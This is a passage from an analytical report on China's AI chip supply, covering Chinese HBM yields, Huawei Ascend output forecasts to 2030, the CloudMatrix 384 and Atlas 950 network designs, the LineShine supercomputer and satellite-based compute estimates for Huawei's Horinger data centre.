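Later news has weakened the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM more than any other part of the estimate. In October 2026 *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report in The Standard, cited two people familiar with CXMT's plans. The company had sent samples of HBM3E, the generation that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use, to several Chinese designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30% of its output met specifications, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests the memory performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

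Stacking explains why HBM yields can be so low. A stack of eight memory dies works only if every layer does. If all the losses came from stacking, a 25% yield would mean that each layer succeeds 84% of the time, and a 70% yield would mean 96%. At 84% per layer, a stack of twelve would work only about 13% of the time. This may be why Huawei lists a 96 GB version of the 950DT as well as a 144 GB one. Epoch AI infers that the 96 GB version has stacks of eight dies instead of twelve, and assumes that all 950DTs made in 2026 are this version.

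Tom's Hardware reported in November that CXMT had also sent Huawei samples of HBM3. That memory would be fast enough for the 950DT, so some of the 240,000 chips may exist. But reaching 240,000 by December would require about a million good stacks from CXMT, which was still producing samples and early batches in the autumn. Epoch AI also expects XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, to supply memory for roughly 30,000 of the 240,000. Tom's Hardware reports that XMC has been building an HBM line since early 2024 and that nobody has confirmed any output.

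AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* is more optimistic, forecasting 7 million Chinese HBM dies in 2026, enough for about 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each at a 70% yield. That arithmetic works only if the 7 million are complete stacks. If they are single dies, as written, they would make 875,000 eight-die stacks, enough at the same yield for about 150,000 Ascend 950DTs.

If Huawei made no 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026, its total would fall by only about 120,000 H100e. The delay matters more for 2027, when the stockpile will be gone and domestic HBM will have to replace it.

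The shortage has raised prices. Reuters reported that smuggled HBM can cost several times the normal price, and that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50%.

### Cambricon and the other customers

Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs AI chips, competes with Huawei for wafers and memory. It aimed to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported, but only about 20% of its largest dies worked. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounted for more than half of its orders.

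Cambricon's accounts suggest it is well short of the target. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $890 million. If it had sold 250,000 chips in that time, it would have received under $3,600 for each, less than half what Huawei appears to receive for an Ascend. Cambricon may sell many cheaper chips, but it more likely sold far fewer than 250,000.

According to TrendForce, Cambricon, Alibaba's chip arm T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Moore Threads and several others all make their chips on N+2. If the 950 is made on N+3, Huawei does not compete with them for the same production line, but both processes need the same kinds of immersion machine, so SMIC can give more machine time to one only by taking it from the other. Low yields on one company's chips also hurt the others, because they use up wafers that could have made working chips.

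Competition for HBM is more direct. *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* (Tom's Hardware) reports that T-Head and Cambricon are testing CXMT's product and could use it commercially in 2027. Epoch AI therefore assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

### The forecast to 2028

To see what Huawei could make without foreign memory, Epoch AI estimates how many Ascends the HBM from CXMT and XMC could supply, leaving out the stockpile, smuggling and chips without HBM. It starts from SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM, but assumes that CXMT reaches these rates only at the end of each year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. These two assumptions cut the 2026 figure to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

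| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT wafers for HBM, per month at year-end | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei's output on Chinese HBM | about 120,000 H100e | just under 1 million H100e |
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Nvidia's lead in total computing power | nearly 200× | about 100× |

Multiplying the two middle leads gives the last row. Huawei's output grows about eightfold in two years but still reaches only about 1% of Nvidia's. Its memory supply catches up quickly, but meanwhile Nvidia provides much more computing power per gigabyte of memory. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, with 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

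This estimate is more a lower bound than a prediction, because Huawei will probably keep obtaining some smuggled memory and can keep making chips like the 950PR. Smuggling would have to grow enormously to make a large difference. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion and bring output to about 11 million H100e, 11% of Nvidia's. Making more chips with phone-type memory would be easier, but Huawei's published roadmap includes none after the 950PR.

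### An optimistic 2030

Epoch AI's calculation for 2030 is much rougher. It assumes that by the end of that year China's memory makers will process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e, or 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

The result depends heavily on two guesses, the wafer count and the chip. Some forecasts put China's DRAM capacity in 2030 at 1.4 million wafers a month. If the same share went to HBM, output would be 8 to 13 million H100e. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, due in 2029, and that each generation doubles the speed of the last, which would make the 980 eight times as fast as the 950. Huawei has published no specifications for the 980. If it had half the assumed speed and the same memory, total output would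 halve.

Even the lower figures would be a very large increase, enough to equip several sites the present size of Colossus 2 each year. Reaching them would take 3 to 4.5 million of the chips assumed in the main scenario, which are far larger and harder to make than the 950.

### More silicon per package, then stacked logic

Improvements in SMIC's process will contribute little to the doubling of speed that Huawei plans for each Ascend generation. Epoch AI expects the 960, due in 2027, to stay on SMIC's N+3 process and the 970, due in late 2028, to move to N+4, which would fit about 20% more transistors into the same area. Huawei says the 970 will be four times as fast as the 950. If speed scales with the number of transistors, the 970 needs about 3.3 times as much silicon as the 950, or some 2,700 square millimetres. That would be nearly seven dies of the 950's size in one package, and a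 failure during assembly would waste all the good dies and memory already inside it.

Ahmad and Wagner think N+4 is achievable without EUV, with a density similar to that of TSMC's N5. But each step towards it adds exposures and leaves less margin for error, so they expect the move to N+4 to take longer and cost more than the move to N+3 did.

Huawei's longer-term answer is to stack one logic die on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Memory makers usually join stacked layers with tiny balls of solder, which are too large and too far apart to connect two halves of a processor. LogicFolding instead uses hybrid bonding, which presses copper pads on the two dies directly together and allows many more connections. Some signals can then travel a short distance between the dies instead of a long path across one, which saves time and power.

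Huawei is trying the technique on phones first. It reports that its folded 2026 Kirin has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint than its predecessor, uses 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher peak clock speed. Epoch AI points out that the power and speed gains come from different settings, so a user gets one or the other. Only the most critical parts of the chip are in two layers.

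Phones come first because stacking reduces yield less for small dies. If a factory bonds whole wafers face to face, a bad die on one wafer ruins the die it meets on the other, so the yield of the pair is the square of the single yield. At the defect density in the earlier table, 49% of stacked phone chips would work, but only about 12% of stacked dies of the 950's size. The factory can avoid much of this loss by cutting up one wafer, testing its dies and placing only the good ones, but that is slower. Heat is also a bigger problem for an Ascend, which draws hundreds of watts, than for a phone chip, which draws perhaps 10.

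Epoch AI puts the first folded Ascend, the 990, in 2030. Nvidia plans to stack logic in its Feynman generation in 2028, on a process with roughly twice N+4's density. Huawei describes its 2031 goal as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process, but that counts the transistors in all the layers. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the goal amounts to 295 million transistors per square millimetre on their measure, and that an AMD accelerator due in 2026 reaches 460 million when its layers are counted the same way. LogicFolding could help Huawei make better chips with SMIC's process, but it is unlikely to affect what a Chinese data centre can contain before 2030.

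### How far the factories depend on foreign machines

All these forecasts assume that SMIC and CXMT can keep running and adding equipment, much of which is foreign. Lithography is the clearest case. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, and ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* puts imports at about 90 a year in 2024 and 2025.

Each lithography machine could in theory expose 2.4 million wafers a year, counting every pass separately. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which need two to four passes, so one wafer takes roughly 100 passes. At that rate, 90 machines could process about 2 million wafers a year, nearly three times the 60,000 a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC's advanced lines in 2026. The real figure is lower because machines stop for maintenance and factories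 also use them for older kinds of chip, but the machines already in China are probably enough for the 950.

The machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site. Fedasiuk and Torres want the US and its allies to end this servicing, and the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would ban both the machines' sale and their servicing. Existing controls often apply to named companies, so a Chinese factory that is not on a list can still buy equipment that SMIC cannot.

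Chinese replacements for foreign lithography machines are at an early stage. In July 2026 Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage* mentioned a report that a state-backed company was starting to mass-produce lithography machines, which Kwang and Lee's *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* describes as immersion machines. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's best-known lithography company, claims its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on production lines and run over 92% of the time, as reported in the state newspaper Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). The figures are for a "dry" machine, without the water layer. Such machines could make a chip's coarser layers, but not the fine ones that need multi-patterning.

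Electronics360 quotes TrendForce analyst Joanne Chiang, who expects "steady, incremental optimization" over the next five years, with much of the work going into proving that Chinese equipment is reliable in live production. A good Chinese immersion machine would let SMIC expand its present process without ASML, but it would not give SMIC EUV.

Multi-patterning also needs more machines to deposit and etch thin films. According to CSIS's sources, as relayed by Zafar in *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, SMIC overcame a major obstacle to expanding 7 nm production by obtaining American deposition tools.

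Stacking memory or logic adds further steps. The factory etches deep holes through each die, fills them with copper, grinds the wafer thin and bonds the layers. According to Epoch AI's survey of these tools, US controls cover the machines that fill the holes, which come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. The controls also cover Lam's etching machines but not Tokyo Electron's. The bonding machines, mainly from the Dutch company Besi and the Austrian company EV Group, are not controlled.

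Chinese demand for the bonding machines rose sharply in 2025, when China's share of Besi's sales went from about 27% in the first half to 45% in the fourth quarter. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, introduced a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Hwatsing makes machines that polish wafers flat before bonding. China also has large packaging companies with decades of experience, and the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its storage chips. Packaging is therefore the part of the supply chain where Chinese factories could do without foreign suppliers soonest, though large logic dies, unlike YMTC's memory, run hot and do not tolerate defects.

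## CloudMatrix 384 and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD: linking weaker chips, and the other parts a cluster needs

Huawei compensates for weaker accelerators by putting many more of them on one fast network. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 Blackwell accelerators in a single rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, and the newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD can in principle link 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. This takes more electricity and many more cables, switch chips and optical modules, and those parts would all have to be Chinese too.

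Big clusters have two kinds of network. A scale-up network is fast enough for a group of accelerators to read each other's memory, and a slower scale-out network connects the groups. When a model is too big for one chip, developers can split each layer across several chips, which must then constantly exchange partial results. That traffic works best inside a scale-up group, so a larger group can hold a larger model.

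### CloudMatrix 384

The table compares the two companies' systems. The bandwidth figures come from Epoch AI, and the rest come from *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, a newsletter essay by leonliao that draws on SemiAnalysis's estimates.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (quadrillion FLOP per second) | 300 | 180 |
| HBM | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB |
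| Scale-up bandwidth per accelerator, each way | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |

Huawei's system has 1.7 times the arithmetic speed and 3.6 times the memory of Nvidia's rack, but it draws 3.9 times the power, so it does about 2.3 times less arithmetic per watt. The speed comparison uses 16-bit arithmetic, which favours Huawei. In a training run that relies on 8-bit arithmetic (FP8), Nvidia's rack would reach about 360 quadrillion operations per second, while Huawei's 16 racks would stay at 300 quadrillion.

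Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, explain how the scale-up network, which Huawei calls UnifiedBus, gives every chip its full bandwidth at once:

1. Each 910C has 14 links, seven per logic die. Each link carries 224 gigabits per second, so a chip can send 392 GB/s, or about 0.4 TB/s.
2. Eight 910Cs share a server with seven switch chips. The accelerators' 112 links all end at these switches.
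3. Each of the seven switches has 16 links to a second layer of switches in separate racks, so 112 links also leave the server.
4. The second layer has 112 switch chips with 48 ports each. Every one of them has one link to each of the 48 servers.

Each server has as many outgoing links as its eight accelerators have in total, so all eight can send data to other servers at full speed simultaneously. Each second-layer switch can pass on data as fast as it arrives if the traffic is spread evenly. Engineers call such a network non-blocking. Two chips that send to the same destination still have to share its links, as in any network. Huawei reports that sending data between servers rather than within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

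Accounts of the wiring differ. Patel and colleagues headlined their analysis "100% Optics, 0% Copper", while Epoch AI says that the links within a rack are copper. Huawei's description fits Epoch AI's account better, because the first-layer switches are in the same server as the accelerators. Optical links are needed mainly to reach the separate switch racks.

Patel and colleagues count 14 optical modules per chip, or 5,376 of the system's 6,912. The other 1,536 presumably serve the scale-out network. If every link has a module at each end, each module would carry about 400 gigabits per second, although Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* describes them as 800-gigabit parts.

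### Why the Atlas 950 cannot do the same

Copying this design for 8,192 accelerators would be very expensive. At eight per server, they would fill 1,024 servers, so each second-layer switch would need 1,024 ports instead of 48. The alternative is to add another layer of switches, but in a non-blocking network each layer has to carry all the traffic at full speed. An Ascend 950DT can send about 1 TB/s, which takes ten 800-gigabit modules at each end of the connection. A single optical layer would therefore need about 164,000 modules, 24 times as many as a whole CloudMatrix 384, and a second optical layer would double that.

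Huawei's engineers published a cheaper design in *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They measured the traffic from training an in-house model with 2 trillion parameters and found that about 97% of it came from splitting layers and long inputs across chips. Developers can usually keep that work within a few dozen neighbouring chips, so UB-Mesh gives each chip its fastest connections to nearby chips and less bandwidth over longer distances. Many of the short connections run directly from chip to chip without a switch. The engineers estimate that 87% of the cables would be copper and about a metre long, and only 6% would be optical.

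Liao and colleagues calculate that UB-Mesh needs 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules than a non-blocking network, and that training is at most 7% slower. Copper also fails less often than optical links, for which they cite an average of five years between failures per link. If CloudMatrix's 6,912 modules form 3,456 links, one would fail about every 13 hours. But the 7% figure is Huawei's own, and the 97% figure for traffic between nearby chips comes from one model. A model that sends more data between distant chips would lose more speed.

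According to Epoch AI, the Atlas 950 follows this pattern. A rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Data going to a nearby chip has a short, fast route, but data leaving the rack shares the rack's outgoing links with traffic from 63 other chips, and data leaving the pod shares the pod's links with traffic from 1,023 others.

Suppose, for illustration, that a pod's outgoing links could carry a quarter of what its chips can send. If every chip sent data to another pod at once, each would get 0.25 TB/s instead of 1 TB/s. Huawei has not published the real ratio. Its headline figure of 16 PB/s for the full system is 8,192 chips times 2 TB/s, counting both directions. It measures how fast the chips can put data into the network, not how fast the data arrives at the other end.

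Epoch AI names two missing figures that would help. Pairwise bandwidth is how fast one chip can send data to another particular chip. Bisection bandwidth is the total capacity of the links between two halves of the system. CloudMatrix's design implies a bisection bandwidth of about 75 TB/s each way, with 192 chips on each side at 392 GB/s. A non-blocking Atlas 950 would reach about 4,100 TB/s, and the real one must be below that.

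### Which workloads suit the design

Huawei's large groups of chips suit mixture-of-experts models best. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute, which helps when the chips are weak. The chips exchange many small messages. Huawei says 96% of them are only two bytes, according to Epoch AI. How fast a chip can handle messages therefore matters more than the bandwidth of its links.

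Zuo and colleagues tested this on CloudMatrix 384 with DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They spread the experts over 320 logic dies, one to a die. Each 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second, compared with the average of 1,850 that DeepSeek reported for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, even though the 910C's peak 8-bit speed is about a quarter lower. The 910C used 8-bit integers in place of FP8, and the model's accuracy stayed close to that of DeepSeek's own service. Huawei ran the test itself, under conditions it chose, so the result shows what a well-tuned system can do rather than what customers usually get.

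The same arrangement would take 160 chips, or two and a half racks, on an Atlas 950. Much of the traffic would leave the rack but could stay within the pod. Training also suits the design if the software keeps split layers within a rack. The design is least suited to work in which every chip exchanges large amounts of data with chips all over the system.

### What has shipped

Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) reported Huawei's claim in September that it had deployed more than 1,000 of these large systems and that the Atlas 950 was in "large-scale commercial use". TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) says the 1,000 are 910C systems. At 384 chips each, 1,000 systems would contain 384,000 910Cs, about 60% of the number Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2024 and 2025. That share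 is plausible, and it would make CloudMatrix the main use of the chip.

The evidence for the Atlas 950 is much thinner. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶然, 2026) describes the machine that Huawei exhibited in Shanghai in July. It had 16 racks and 1,024 accelerators, an eighth of the maximum. Its connections were electrical within each rack and optical between racks. Some of the optical connections passed through optical circuit switches, which redirect light without converting it to an electrical signal.

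Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* noted in September that Huawei's website did not list the 8,192-chip version, so it was unclear what customers were using. Huawei expects Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT only in 2027. Remarks by Huawei's chairman in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* confirm that the company cannot make enough chips even for China.

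All the performance figures for the Atlas 950 are Huawei's own specifications. Outside tests should become easier once customers can rent the hardware. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei's cloud business planned to start renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November.

### Where the other chips come from

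Chinese companies design or make a version of almost every other semiconductor in these systems. The evidence is weaker for some parts because nobody has said which factory made them.

| Part | Number in a CloudMatrix 384 | Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|
| Kunpeng processors | 192 | Huawei design, factory not named |
| Switch chips | 448 | Huawei design, factory not named |
| Ordinary memory (DRAM) | not stated | CXMT, in volume |
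| Flash storage | outside the system | YMTC, in volume |
| Optical modules | 6,912 | Chinese assembly, in volume |
| Lasers | at least one per module | Some Chinese, but the fastest have mostly been foreign |
| Power chips | not stated | Several makers, in volume |

TSMC made the Kunpeng 920 CPU, launched in 2019, until the US rules of 2020 stopped it. Zuo and colleagues do not name a foundry for the CPUs in CloudMatrix, but SMIC's 7 nm process is an obvious candidate for any made since TSMC stopped. The Atlas 950 needs one CPU for every four accelerators, compared with one for every two in CloudMatrix.

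Switch chips could be a bigger burden. CloudMatrix has 336 of them in its servers and 112 in its switch racks, more than one per accelerator. If SMIC makes them on its advanced lines, they use wafers that could have gone to Ascend chips. UB-Mesh would reduce this problem by replacing many of the large switches with direct cables.

Memory and storage are easier, because CXMT and YMTC already make DRAM and flash in large quantities. CloudMatrix connects to its storage over standard Ethernet, so a site's owner could use Chinese drives without redesigning anything else.

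Optical modules are harder to judge, because Chinese companies assemble a large share of the world's supply but some of the chips inside come from abroad. Most fast modules contain a signal processor, usually from Broadcom or Marvell of the US, that cleans up the data. CloudMatrix uses linear modules, which leave that chip out and rely on circuits in the switches at either end. That removes one foreign dependency, but the modules still need lasers, light detectors and amplifiers.

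Power electronics look like the smallest problem, because power chips use old manufacturing processes that do not need advanced lithography, and SMIC already makes many of these chips.

### LineShine as a test of Chinese parts

LineShine, a supercomputer at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, has led the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers since June 2026. State media call it fully domestic. It uses matrix units built into the 304 cores of each LX2 processor instead of separate accelerators. The cores use the instruction set of the British company Arm. Each LX2 has 32 GB of HBM and 256 GB of ordinary DDR5 memory.

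The 13,789,440 cores that TOP500 (2026) lists for LineShine correspond to 22,680 nodes with two LX2s each. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a brain simulation run on the machine, gives the same number of nodes. Some other accounts give 20,480.

Nobody has publicly established who made the LX2. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, writes that the manufacturer and the fabrication process are "not stated". Jon Peddie Research (2026) attributes the chip to Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* notes that the project's pilot phase reportedly ran on Kunpeng servers, and suggests by elimination that the chip was made on SMIC's 7 nm process.

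The software provides some circumstantial support. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026) used Huawei's BiSheng compiler and its Hyper MPI communication library on the machine. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) used Huawei's mathematics library in training a scientific AI model.

SMIC could easily have made enough chips for LineShine, which contains about 91,000 compute dies. If those dies were as large as the 910C's and had the yield assumed earlier for a die of that size, SMIC would have needed about 6,500 wafers, roughly a tenth of one month's forecast advanced capacity. Building LineShine therefore did little to test whether China can make such parts in volume.

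Global Times' *China's supercomputer returns to top of global ranking* (2026) describes the HBM as the first developed in China, and People's Daily Online's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) also calls it homegrown. Neither article names the manufacturer, so the memory could have been developed in China but made in a foreign factory.

The stacks are also unusually small. Each LX2 has eight stacks, so each stack holds 4 GB, against 16 GB in the 910C. If they have four layers, they would be much easier to make. At the 84% success rate per layer implied by CXMT's reported yields, half of four-layer stacks would work, compared with a quarter of eight-layer ones. The whole machine has about 1,450 TB of HBM, the same amount as 15,000 of the smaller Ascend 950DTs.

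The origin of the other parts is less well documented. The LingQi network is a proprietary design with four layers of switches, only one of them optical. TechSpot (2026) reports that the processors, networking and storage are all domestic apart from Arm's instruction set, which is a licensed design rather than a component. Dongarra's report does not identify the makers of the 11,600 TB of DDR5, the switch chips or the optical parts.

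LineShine's TOP500 rank is a poor measure of its capacity for AI. The list ranks machines by how fast they solve a large set of equations in FP64, a 64-bit number format that scientific simulations need but AI models do not. LineShine reached 2.198 exaFLOP per second (an exaFLOP is a billion billion operations), and the American El Capitan reached 1.809. On a related test that allows lower precision, LineShine came fourth with 7.92, while El Capitan reached 16.7. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes the gap to LineShine's lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators.

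LineShine's peak FP16 speed is about 11 exaFLOP per second, or roughly 11,000 H100e, which is 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2. About 38 CloudMatrix 384s would match LineShine's speed and draw about 21 megawatts, half as much power. Microsoft's Eagle, with about 14,400 H100s, is faster at FP16 than LineShine but ranks only seventh. The list also covers only machines whose owners submit results. China largely stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, and many of the largest AI clusters, including Colossus 2, do not appear on it.

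## Huawei's Horinger site: measuring a data centre from outside

Huawei does not publish how many chips run at its Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI estimates, mainly from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, that about 113,000 Ascend accelerators were running there by August 2026, with about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. News reports describe other Chinese sites as several times larger, but the reported sizes mostly refer to planned electrical power, not installed chips.

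Horinger lies near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. A government programme called "Eastern Data, Western Compute" steers data centres towards western China, where electricity is cheaper. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects under the programme. Builders began clearing land for Huawei's campus in October 2023, in three zones called West, South and North.

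*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI studied the campus. According to Huawei's documents, the site has "hypernode" servers, large linked groups of accelerators like the CloudMatrix 384, designed mainly for training and running large models. This persuaded Cottier and Bye that much of the campus is for AI, although it probably has other users too.

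### From cooling units to megawatts

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the building has to release outdoors. The cooling equipment stands on the roof or beside the walls, where satellites can see it. Its capacity limits how much electricity the servers can use, so it can be used to estimate the building's maximum IT power.

Horinger has two kinds of cooling unit, air-cooled chillers and cooling towers. An air-cooled chiller works like a large refrigerator, with fans that blow outdoor air across hot coils. A cooling tower evaporates some of the building's warm water, which cools the rest. According to Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, Epoch AI's model uses the number and diameter of the fans and the area each unit covers.

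A simplified formula for an air-cooled unit shows why fan size is informative:

heat removed per second = air density × heat capacity of air × fan area × air speed × temperature rise

A fan one metre across has an area of 0.79 square metres. If it moves air at 8 metres per second and the air leaves 10°C warmer, it removes about 75 kilowatts of heat, so a chiller with 20 such fans removes about 1.5 megawatts. A satellite image shows the fan area but not the air speed, and halving the speed would halve the heat removed. Jacobs reports that uncertainty about fan speed can change the capacity estimate by as much as a factor of two.

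Cooling towers need a different calculation. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so a tower that removes one megawatt by evaporation alone loses about 1.5 tonnes of water an hour. A tower can remove much more heat than a chiller of the same size, so an analyst who mistakes one for the other will get the wrong power figure even if they count the units correctly.

Cooling equipment also helps separate AI buildings from ordinary ones. The three zones at Horinger have nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North have far less cooling. In an image from 18 August 2026, one had three towers and a few small chillers, and another had no cooling equipment that the analysts could make out. AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry average power in the same space, so Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone. They counted two buildings in the West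 and two in the South, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power in total.

### Signs that a building is running

A finished building with cooling units on its roof may still be empty. Cottier and Bye looked for two signs of activity.

Satellite images can show whether fans are turning. Many imaging satellites record each colour of light at a slightly different moment and combine the results. A still object lines up in all the colours, but a turning fan blade moves between exposures and leaves coloured copies of itself, which the analysts call "ghosts".

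Water vapour is the other sign. Air leaving a working cooling tower is warm and damp, and some of its moisture condenses into a visible cloud when it meets colder air. This cloud is good evidence that the tower is working, but a working tower may produce none on a warm, dry day.

Neither sign shows how much of the building is in use. A few fans would also turn during equipment tests, or if only one floor held servers. Epoch AI therefore also checked for finished construction, backup generators and parked cars. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a date for each building, and the table shows what each building adds to the total.

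| Building | Zone | Running from | IT power added | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | South | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 | South | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | West | December 2026 (expected) | 46 MW | 23,000 |
| 6 | South | February 2028 (expected) | 135 MW | 37,000 |

The evidence of operation is strongest for Building 1, which had moving fans in June 2025 and vapour in March 2026. The March image also showed towers at Building 4, but there was no vapour above them and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch AI did not count the building as fully running until moving fans appeared in May.

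The local government announced that Building 2 had completed its acceptance filing around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI added three months for installing servers to reach the December date.

### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI estimates that the three running buildings have 170 MW of IT power. This is less than the cooling equipment could support because Epoch AI assumes that only part of the rack space is in use. It multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks occupied across the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. The same adjustment reduces the 286 MW for all four buildings to about 217 MW, close to the 216 MW that Epoch AI expects once Building 2 opens.

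The number of chips then depends on the power each one needs, including its share of the CPUs and network. Dividing 170 MW by 113,000 chips gives 1.5 kW each, which is close to the CloudMatrix 384's 1.46 kW per chip (559 kW for 384 Ascend 910Cs).

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI inferred the types from its estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips went into service four months after sale. It estimated that Building 1 has a mixture of 910Cs and older 910Bs and the other buildings have only 910Cs, with about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation in total.

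The conversion to H100e is easy to repeat. Epoch AI counts the 910B as about a third of an H100:

- 105,000 × 0.76 = 79,800
- 8,000 × 0.33 = 2,600
- Total = 82,400 H100e

Epoch AI's figure is 81,000 H100e, and the difference is small compared with its 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. For a training run that relies on FP8, which neither chip supports, the site would provide only about 41,000 H100e.

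Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger because it has 5.6 times the IT power (946 MW against 170 MW) and its chips provide about 2.5 times as much computing power per megawatt. The power ratio comes from the cooling estimates, but the efficiency ratio comes from the chips' specifications, so Epoch AI's study assumed Huawei's disadvantage in efficiency rather than measuring it.

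A leading training run would be slow at Horinger. Even if all three buildings could work as one cluster, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at 35% utilisation would take about 200 days, or more than a year if it needed FP8. A run the size of Grok 4's would take half as long.

### How far to trust the estimate

Epoch AI compared its cooling-based estimate of the campus's power, 286 MW, with two other clues. *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article from the Spanish technology site Xataka, gives 304 MW for the electrical substation, 6% above the cooling estimate, and 230 MW for the backup generators, 20% below it.

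The figures agree less closely if these are the ratings of the equipment, because a substation has to power the cooling as well as the servers. Epoch AI puts total power at 20 to 50% above IT power, so a 304 MW substation could support 203 to 253 MW of servers. That is too little for all four buildings at full capacity, but most of that range is enough for the 216 MW expected after the occupancy adjustment. Generator capacity is a less precise check, because a training job can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, so an owner may choose not to back up every server.

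These comparisons test only the power estimate. They do not show which chips are in the racks, how many racks are full or how busy the chips are. The average data centre in Epoch AI's database draws 60 to 80% of its capacity.

The table shows how much the figure of 81,000 H100e changes under other assumptions, taken one at a time.

| Changed assumption | H100e in operation |
|---|---|
| All racks full | 107,000 |
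| Half of the racks full | 53,000 |
| True cooling capacity 1.4 times higher | 113,000 |
| True cooling capacity 1.4 times lower | 58,000 |
| Building 5 holds Ascend 950s, not 910Cs | 65,000 |

Rack occupancy is a weak step because the 76% is an average for a whole district, where most data centres may be very different from Huawei's. The chip shortage could leave Huawei with more empty racks than its neighbours, or Huawei could fill its flagship campus first. A rack can also count as occupied while using much less power than it was designed for.

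Chip type matters because Huawei's accelerators differ in computing power per watt. Building 5 started running in August, so assuming a four-month lag between sale and operation, its chips were sold around April, when the Ascend 950 was already in mass production. Epoch AI expects Building 6 to hold 950s, and its figures for that building imply about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. If Building 5 had the same chips, it would contain fewer accelerators, each with a lower 8-bit rating, and the site's total computing power would fall by about a fifth.

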